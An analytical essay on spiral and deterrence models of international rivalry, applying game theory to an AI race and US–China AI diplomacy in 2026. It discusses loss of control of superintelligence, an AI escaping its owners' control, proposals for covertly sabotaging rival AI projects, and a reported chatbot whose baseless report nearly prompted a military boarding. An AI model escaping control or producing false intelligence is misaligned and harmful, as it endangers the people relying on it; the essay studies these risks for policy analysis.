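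The reaction at home to Nixon's trip to China was mild. A conservative congressman, John Ashbrook, ran against him for the Republican nomination and got about a tenth of the vote in the first primary. Nixon's popularity rose after the trip, and he won 49 states in November 1972. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about.

All this fits the theory, but the case is weaker evidence than the proverb implies. American opinion was already changing before Nixon announced the trip. In polls from the spring of 1971, more Americans favoured admitting the People's Republic to the United Nations than opposed it. Both governments were also worried about the Soviet Union. Kreps and colleagues think that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone to China too, but with more political damage at home.

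Carter, a Democrat, completed the normalization of relations with China. On 1 January 1979 he opened full diplomatic relations with Beijing, broke them off with Taiwan, and gave notice that he was ending the American defence treaty with the island. Senator Barry Goldwater sued to stop him from ending the treaty and lost. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which committed the United States to providing Taiwan with defensive weapons. Beijing has complained about the resulting arms sales ever since, so it also bore some of the consequences of the opposition Carter faced at home.

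### How a hawk looks from abroad

Reassurance has to convince the rival as well as voters at home, and a hawkish reputation that helps a leader with voters may hurt with the rival. In 2021 the researchers who devised the Arctic scenario reversed it. A Russian leader known as either a hawk or a dove closed some of his Arctic bases, and American respondents decided whether the United States should close some of its own. One survey of 2,186 people described the United States as the stronger power in the region, and the other, of 2,389 people, described it as the weaker.

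When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base out of seven, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and 46 percent if he was a dove. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. When the United States was weaker and would remain so, few respondents wanted to close American bases, whoever led Russia.

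Larger gestures drew more support for reciprocating. When Russia was stronger and closed seven of its nine bases instead of one, support rose from 18 to 44 percent. Based on the theory of costly signals, the researchers had expected the leader's reputation to matter less after such a large sacrifice, but doves kept roughly the same lead over hawks. The results were similar among respondents who resembled political elites in age, education, income and interest in politics.

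Governments have sometimes preferred to deal with a hawk anyway, because they want an agreement that will last. According to Goldfien, Sadat complained in 1975 that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. He was encouraged when Begin, a hard-liner, became prime minister two years later. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted giving up the Sinai, there must be no alternative. So a hawk may have to give up more to seem sincere, but is more likely to get the agreement approved.

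### Why the advantage often goes unused

In the numerical example, the hawk persuades voters by rarely proposing conciliation, and so misses 28 of the 40 occasions when conciliation would have been right. A dove who could persuade the same voters would miss only four. The hawk advantage therefore does not mean that electing hawks makes peace more likely. The advantage helps most under a moderate hawk, who is tough enough for voters to believe but still willing to propose conciliation.

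Trump's meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in June 2018 was a test of this advantage. The month before, Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump's reputation might protect him at home. Kreps and colleagues doubted that he would concede enough to get a deal. They also thought that Democratic voters would disapprove of anything he did, and that any gain in popularity would soon fade, as Obama's had within weeks of the killing of Osama bin Laden. Trump had enough freedom at home to negotiate, and he seems to have suffered little political damage from suspending large military exercises with South Korea. But the two governments still disagreed too much to reach a deal when they held talks in Hanoi the following February, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

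Doves can succeed against heavy opposition. In 1970 the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted the borders left by the Second World War. He lost his majority as deputies defected over this policy, and in April 1972 the opposition came within two votes of replacing him. Brandt survived partly because East German intelligence had bribed at least one opposition deputy. He won the election that November, which suggests that a dove can also persuade voters by showing results.

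### Hawks on both sides

Politicians can also compete to look tougher than each other, which is called outbidding, and even a hawk can lose this contest. In the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower had evidence from spy planes against this claim but would not publish it, and Nixon, his vice president, lost narrowly. Kennedy then expanded the American missile force, even after satellites had shown that the Soviet Union was far behind. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so they saw the stronger side building more.

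In the naval race before 1914, hawks in both Britain and Germany pressed for more ships. In Britain in 1909, part of the Liberal cabinet thought four new battleships would be enough. The Conservative opposition took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually built eight. In Germany the Navy League, a mass organisation that campaigned for a bigger fleet, at times attacked even Admiral Tirpitz for asking for too little. Campaigners in each country could cite speeches from the other as evidence of a threat.

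In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2024) found a mechanism for this using a survey experiment on presidential approval. Aggressive language from a foreign leader raised the approval an American president could expect from fighting and lowered the value of a compromise. Respondents also cared about fairness. In some conflicts, a president seeking approval would do best with an equal division of the disputed goods and would have reason to gamble on war if offered less.

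Suppose the leader of country B expects 52 percent approval for a compromise and 48 percent for standing firm. A minister in country A, facing an election, then makes a threatening speech that moves three points from compromise to standing firm. That is now the more popular choice in B, 51 to 49, so B's leader drops the compromise and gives a harsh speech, which raises the reward for toughness in A. This can happen even if neither leader has misunderstood the other, so Van Evera's advice to study the rival's perceptions would not stop it. Such leaders do better to prepare a deal in private and, if they can, wait until after an election.

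Conciliation can also become less politically damaging to a leader at home. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for a less interventionist American foreign policy, cites a Manhattan Institute survey of Republicans. Among those under 50, 45 percent saw China as a power to cooperate with and 24 percent as an adversary. Among those over 65, the figures were 18 and 67 percent. Older people vote more reliably, so a Republican president may not benefit from younger Republicans' views for some time.

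### Leaders who face no voters

Most of this research concerns democracies, although most major rivalries include at least one government that does not face competitive elections. Goldfien argues that doves have the advantage under such governments. A dictator has less need to persuade the public, so a dovish reputation does little harm, and a dovish dictator wants peace more than a hawkish one does. Some dictators answer to generals or party leaders, but these people usually know as much about foreign affairs as the dictator, so they don't need to infer from a hawk's change of heart that conciliation is wise.

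The best pairing in this theory is a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading an autocracy, such as Reagan and Gorbachev or Begin and Sadat. Sadat governed with little regard for public opinion. Police broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and he carried on when his foreign ministers resigned. Goldfien also contrasts King Hussein of Jordan, a dove who made peace with Israel in the 1990s, with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, a hawk who did not.

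Goldfien examined only two successful cases in detail, both with the pairing the theory favours, so they cannot show how often other pairings fail. Nixon's trip to China fits the theory poorly because Mao was not a dove. Powerful insiders can also know as much as the leader and still disagree with him. An autocrat may not need to persuade them, but he has to survive their opposition. Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and soldiers in Sadat's own army killed him.

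Public anger can matter in autocracies too, though the government has more control over it. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. Beijing allowed large protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Weiss argues that allowing protests shows resolve because they are risky to stop once they grow, while preventing them shows a willingness to compromise. If American officials hear that Chinese public opinion rules out a concession, they can therefore look at whether Beijing is encouraging or restraining that opinion.

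## What changes when rivals share a common danger

A common enemy can bring rivals together, as fear of Germany did for Britain and France after 1904. The rivalry itself can also create a common danger. Two nuclear powers in a crisis can stumble into a war that ruins both, and two countries racing to build a powerful technology can cause an accident that neither can contain. Such a danger gives even an ambitious state a selfish reason to hold back, so it changes the advice that follows from both models.

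### One rivalry, four games

Suppose two states can each race to build something or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Now suppose that racing can also cause a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 10, whoever started it. Every expected payoff then falls by 10 times the chance of catastrophe, which is zero if both hold back. If the chance is 25 percent when one state races and 30 percent when both do, a lone racer gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and its restrained rival gets 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. Two racers get 1 − 3 = −2 each. The game is now a stag hunt, because a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) but still does better to race if its rival races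 (−2 against −2.5).

Other probabilities produce other games. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state in every row.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races, if both race | Racing alone | Restrained alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15% | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25%, 30% | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 10%, 30% | 4 | −1 | −2 | Chicken |
| 25%, 40% | 2.5 | −2.5 | −3 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

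Two thresholds separate these games. A state gains 2 by racing against a restrained rival, so racing is no longer worthwhile if it creates a danger above 20 percent. Joining a race the rival has already begun gains the state only 1, so it isn't worthwhile if it adds more than 10 percentage points to the danger.

Reassurance matters most in the stag hunt, where fear of the other side is the only reason left to race. Both states began with the preferences of a greedy state. Each most wanted to race alone, and would have raced however much it trusted the other. The shared danger removed what they stood to gain by racing alone. A government can therefore be in a situation where the spiral model recommends conciliation, even though its rival is as ambitious as ever.

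In a game of chicken, a state benefits from seeming certain to race. It gets 4, because its rival will hold back and accept −1 rather than race too and get −2. A promise of restraint would only encourage the rival to race. Concessions are therefore dangerous here, as the deterrence model predicts, even though both sides fear the catastrophe equally.

### Trusting a rival's judgement of the danger

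So far both states have agreed on the chances. Suppose instead that A puts them at 25 and 30 percent, while B puts them at 10 and 15. B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. A would hold back if B did, but it knows what B believes, so it expects B to race and races too. Promises of goodwill cannot help, because A doubts B's judgement, not its motives.

Suspicion alone can have the same effect. If *p* is the chance that B will hold back, restraint is worth 3*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by holding back only if *p* is above one half. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B takes the danger lightly, A will race, even if B is as worried as A.

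The less worried side can also benefit from the disagreement. If A puts the chances at 25 and 40 percent, it will hold back no matter what B does, and B can race alone. A government therefore has a reason to hide its fears from a rival, but also a reason to exaggerate them if it hopes to talk the rival out of racing. So warnings about a shared danger are as hard to interpret as declarations of peaceful intent, and rivals have to trust each other's estimate of the danger as well as each other's motives.

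### Nuclear war

Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons had changed what military power could do. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither could protect itself by winning a war, and each depended on the other's restraint. He expected this to make crises rare and the status quo easier to preserve, and thought the exact balance of warheads should matter little.

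If so, a frightened state with a secure retaliatory force can watch its rival build more missiles without fearing conquest, and an ambitious state has to be careful too. Yet the superpowers' leaders never fully acted on this logic, and both sides kept building for fear of falling behind. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that if neither side dares to start a nuclear war, an aggressor may feel freer to start a smaller one.

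The shared danger also makes threats of war harder to believe, because few people would expect a government to deliberately destroy its own country over a disputed city. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state can threaten to run a risk of war rather than threaten war itself. It takes a step that might escalate beyond its control, such as sending troops, and the rival must then decide whether to keep sharing the risk.

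Suppose the city is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and nuclear war would cost each of them 100. If A expects to get the city unless war breaks out, it should accept any risk *r* for which 10(1 − *r*) is greater than 100*r*, or up to about 9 percent. B's limit is about 4 percent, so if A takes a step that carries a 5 percent risk, B should back down. This is a game of chicken, in which the side that cares more, or appears to, has the advantage. But if B thinks the step carries only a 2 percent risk, B also stands firm, and both face the full 5 percent. Ten such steps would bring the chance of war to 40 percent.

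People who study AI often borrow from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and lists disagreement about the risks as one difference between the two technologies. After Hiroshima, the destructive power of an atomic bomb was clear. Physicists could even calculate more unusual risks. Before the first test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that.

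No one can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The main fear is loss of control, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. If researchers in the same field are this divided, two rival governments can hardly count on agreeing about the risk.

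The history of arms control is also discouraging. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after both had become vulnerable. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

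### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Each of *n* teams has a randomly assigned skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

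Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, so

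*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or 1 if that is smaller. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

This is close to spiral reasoning. Nobody wants a disaster, and the teams cut safety because they fear that others will win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Their result about information is more awkward for advocates of reassurance, who usually favour openness. If everyone can see that the second-best team is close behind, the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead. But the model covers only openness about how far each team has got, not openness about how careful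 it is.

The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a fully hated rival. Later writers dropped that assumption, and their results allow for more restraint.

### Does racing to superintelligence defeat itself?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the simplest version. Suppose winning safely is worth *W*, a disaster is worth −*D*, and nothing changes if nobody builds. A state whose rival has paused should then pause too if the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if the disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. At the 10 percent threshold, the researchers in the surveys are split almost evenly over whether the race is a stag hunt.

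In the post's basic model, only the first AI matters, so a second racer adds no danger and the game is almost always a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Its author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing could become the best choice whatever the rival did. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the threshold for a stag hunt, but it does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both states may prefer a race to a mutual pause when disaster is very unlikely.

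Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from the inside. They accept its premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. A rival would then see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The racing state could escape this danger in only three ways:

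- The rival does not understand what superintelligence means, in which case it is not racing and there is no need to beat it.
- The project stays secret, which the size of the data centres makes unlikely.
- The rival thinks it can win, in which case the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

Spying does not make the race safer. If the rival can steal the research, the lead disappears, and a rival that cannot steal it has more reason to use force. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

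Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections might provide enough assurance. Their view is close to the spiral model because they assume that states mainly want to survive. They also draw on deterrence, since they think the fear of attack might be enough to enforce an agreement.

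Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who hold both premises. A government that expects to control the technology would value racing alone at much more than 2. They themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To change that decision, China would have to convince the United States that the chance of China building it was below 10 percent.

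Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control must be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If losing safely still brings 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

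The outcome can be different when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". This fits the deterrence model, since the leader's restraint gives its rival an opportunity to exploit.

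*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of racing exceed the advantage of coming first. But its model assumes that both countries perceive the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. These models therefore show what rivals could do once they agreed about the danger, but don't explain how they might come to agree.

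### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a voluntary halt to work, because armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose to rely on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and use missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its owner kept control of it.

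The threat could work even on a state that thinks the danger is small. In the game with chances of 10 and 15 percent, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose the rival would disable a lone racer's project with probability *q*, leaving the racer with a payoff of 1. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds one-third. The proposal's greatest attraction is that the two sides don't need to agree about the risk of catastrophe.

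Rivals do need to agree on what counts as racing. If the rival also has a 25 percent chance of wrongly sabotaging a state that is holding back, restraint is worth only 2.5, and *q* must exceed one-half. As with any threat, the target has to believe it will be left alone if it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on a clear ladder of escalation, spare data centres that run only ordinary services, and accept inspections. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site complies without revealing anything else about it.

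Hendrycks and colleagues offer a theory of deterrence that does not assume a greedy rival, as the deterrence model does. They think states compete for security rather than dominance, and that a state sabotages another's project out of fear.

Critics doubt that the threat would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's work and damage it enough, though states could improve both abilities. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that projects would be hard to protect, because moving data centres underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and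 rivals could sabotage the work.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a rival's computers will produce. A government that thought its project safe would see the sabotage as unprovoked aggression, which could start a spiral. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of a simple game between the United States and China, even though both economies would grow most if they cooperated. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included shared existential risks.

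### Reassurance before a shift in power

If states are tempted to attack because they fear a rival's future power, the leading state could try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Others would have the usual reasons to doubt such a promise, since a greedy government may behave well until it is strong and a peaceful one may not last. The doubts are greater with AI because it might bring a very large gain in power, and overwhelming power might itself change what a government wants.

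But the promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 60 percent chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance of ruin. If the rival would risk a preventive war once that chance reached 20 percent, a promise that lowers the last estimate to 40 percent is enough, because the chance of ruin falls to 17 percent.

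Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also favour reassurance. They argue that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to bomb another's data centres over work that looks harmless. But Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it saw a rival's AI improving very quickly. They worry most about a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Osgood described, in which American talk of a race pushes China into one.

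Rendall and colleagues also think even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, which can leave the decision to the least cautious one. If a project is too dangerous and each developer has a 90 percent chance of realising this, the chance that at least one of two developers goes ahead is 19 percent. With ten developers, it is 65 percent.

One remedy Rendall and colleagues suggest is sharing safety research, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. They think that sharing AI safety research would signal a wish to cooperate. It would be weak evidence of a state's motives, because a greedy state would also benefit from a rival's safety. But it would be better evidence that the government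 takes the danger seriously, which a rival also needs to know. Sharing may be hardest for the technologies where it would help most. Hatz reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

Safer technology can also make racing more tempting. In the game at the start of this section, suppose shared research cuts the chances of catastrophe from 25 and 30 percent to 10 and 15. This helps two states that were already racing, because each one's payoff rises from −2 to −0.5. But two states that had been holding back now face a prisoner's dilemma, and if they start to race, each one's payoff falls from 3 to −0.5.

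## Which model fits the US–China competition in AI?

In 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times and agreed that their governments would talk about the dangers of AI. That year the US government also tightened its controls on advanced chips, and American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI systems. People who think China is frightened and people who think it is ambitious can both find support in this record.

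### The spiral reading

Under the spiral model, each country hurries because it fears what the other would do with a lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger American security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

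Chip controls can turn this fear into a spiral. A country that cannot count on buying foreign chips has a reason to make its own, and its progress then alarms the people who wanted the controls. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced AI chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A frightened government might well refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off, but a government planning a conflict would also want its own chips.

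Some scholars think the talk of a race began mostly on the American side. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and benefit from policies meant to beat a rival. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

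This is good evidence that China has not declared a race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it is not running one, because a government that is behind and wants to dominate has strong reason to keep quiet about it.

The dispute is partly about what the two countries are competing for. Chinese companies are competing for customers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the two governments discussed, reports traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' AI models. American models had 76 percent of the traffic in September 2025, but a year later Chinese models were handling about three times as much as American ones. The commentary also cites a 2026 Stanford report that found the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in about 55 percent of head-to-head comparisons. These figures show a close commercial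 contest, which could exist whether or not the Chinese government wanted to reach superintelligence first.

### The deterrence reading

Supporters of the deterrence reading think the American lead is worth keeping. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead also gives a country time to make its systems safe. If making a new system safe takes four extra months of work, a country six months ahead can do the work and stay in front, but a country three months ahead must choose between safety and its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a comfortable margin and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

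Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let the lead become decisive without attacking, and then accept American terms. It also assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and, in their view, shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control.

The second part of the deterrence reading is that China would exploit restraint. Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. A headline beside Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the AI talks should cover next, reported that Washington had also blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian firms,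 one of them linked to the Chinese company Alibaba.

According to Huxiu, three American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers so that it cheaply acquires some of the original's abilities.

If the accusations are true, they support the hawks' practical point that Chinese companies would use a pause by American ones to catch up. They do not show what China would do once it had caught up, because almost any company that was behind would look for cheap ways to close the gap, including one whose government feared being dominated.

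The deterrence model also assumes that the rival knows it has nothing to fear. It is hard to believe that China's government thinks so when the United States restricts its chip supply and Chinese citizens overwhelmingly told Tsinghua University researchers that the United States was trying to contain their country.

### Beijing's versions

In public, Chinese officials describe a shared danger that the two countries should manage as equals. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the AI talks integral to "strategic stability" between the two countries and said the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article about the November agenda reposted on Wallstreetcn, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television,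 reported that both sides wanted to cooperate and that the remaining difficulty was how to do so.

In a firmer Chinese version, the United States is the ambitious side. On 6 November Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" over recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, in which China insists on equal terms so that Washington cannot set the definition alone.

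A Chinese hawk could use public statements to make a respectable case against the United States. The country is ahead, its president talks about winning, and its declared aim is dominance. Americans may reasonably answer that politicians talk this way to please voters, but they should then consider that a Chinese official who says something threatening may also be speaking to a domestic audience.

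### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN story published a few days before the Washington summit, an American special operations analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless.

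The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the incident. Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the AI agreement that followed, but its only evidence is that the dates are close. Neither government has linked the incident to the agreement.

On the day of the Washington meeting, Trump posted that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI must always be under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

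The two governments even worded the announcement differently, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China referred to AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026". China's Commerce Ministry counted a discussion at the trade talks just before the summit as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

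The incident channel was equally vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what notice each side had to give the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still unclear on 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

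Before Shenzhen, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether the dialogue met in November is uncertain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, does not mention a session. Caixin's commentary, published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month. The officials may have met quietly.

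Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the main reported result on AI. Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general call for coordination on security risks and for human control, so the evidence for the military agreement comes only from the American side. Bessent also described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations.

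*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while both of them were in charge, which gives little reassurance about their successors. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before they met, and a suspicious Chinese official could easily conclude that the restrictions were a better guide to American policy than Trump's warm words.

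### Would a state seeking dominance have done the same?

| Move in 2026 | Why a state seeking dominance might make it too |
|---|---|
| Both agree to an AI dialogue | It can learn how the other side tests its systems, and leave whenever it likes |
| Both agree to an incident channel | It does not want a war by accident either |
| Both reportedly agree to keep humans in military decisions | It wants control of its own forces, and nobody can check |
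| Xi calls for human control of AI | It is behind, and gains if the leader slows down |
| Trump resists new rules | It wants to keep its lead |
| Washington restricts overseas computing | It wants a weaker rival |
| China orders few H200s | It wants a supply that would survive a conflict |

A frightened state could have made every one of these moves as well. Together they should hardly change anyone's estimate of either government's motives.

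The American decision to allow any H200 sales comes closer to a costly signal, because a government determined to dominate would be reluctant to sell its rival such useful chips. Rendall and colleagues treat the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But Nvidia earns money from the sales, so Beijing could reasonably attribute them to commercial motives.

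### Why AI is hard to read

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits that description, which makes a spiral harder to avoid. The same chips can run a hospital's software, find weaknesses in a power grid or plan an air campaign. An American official who sees a new Chinese data centre can't tell from its size which of these it is for.

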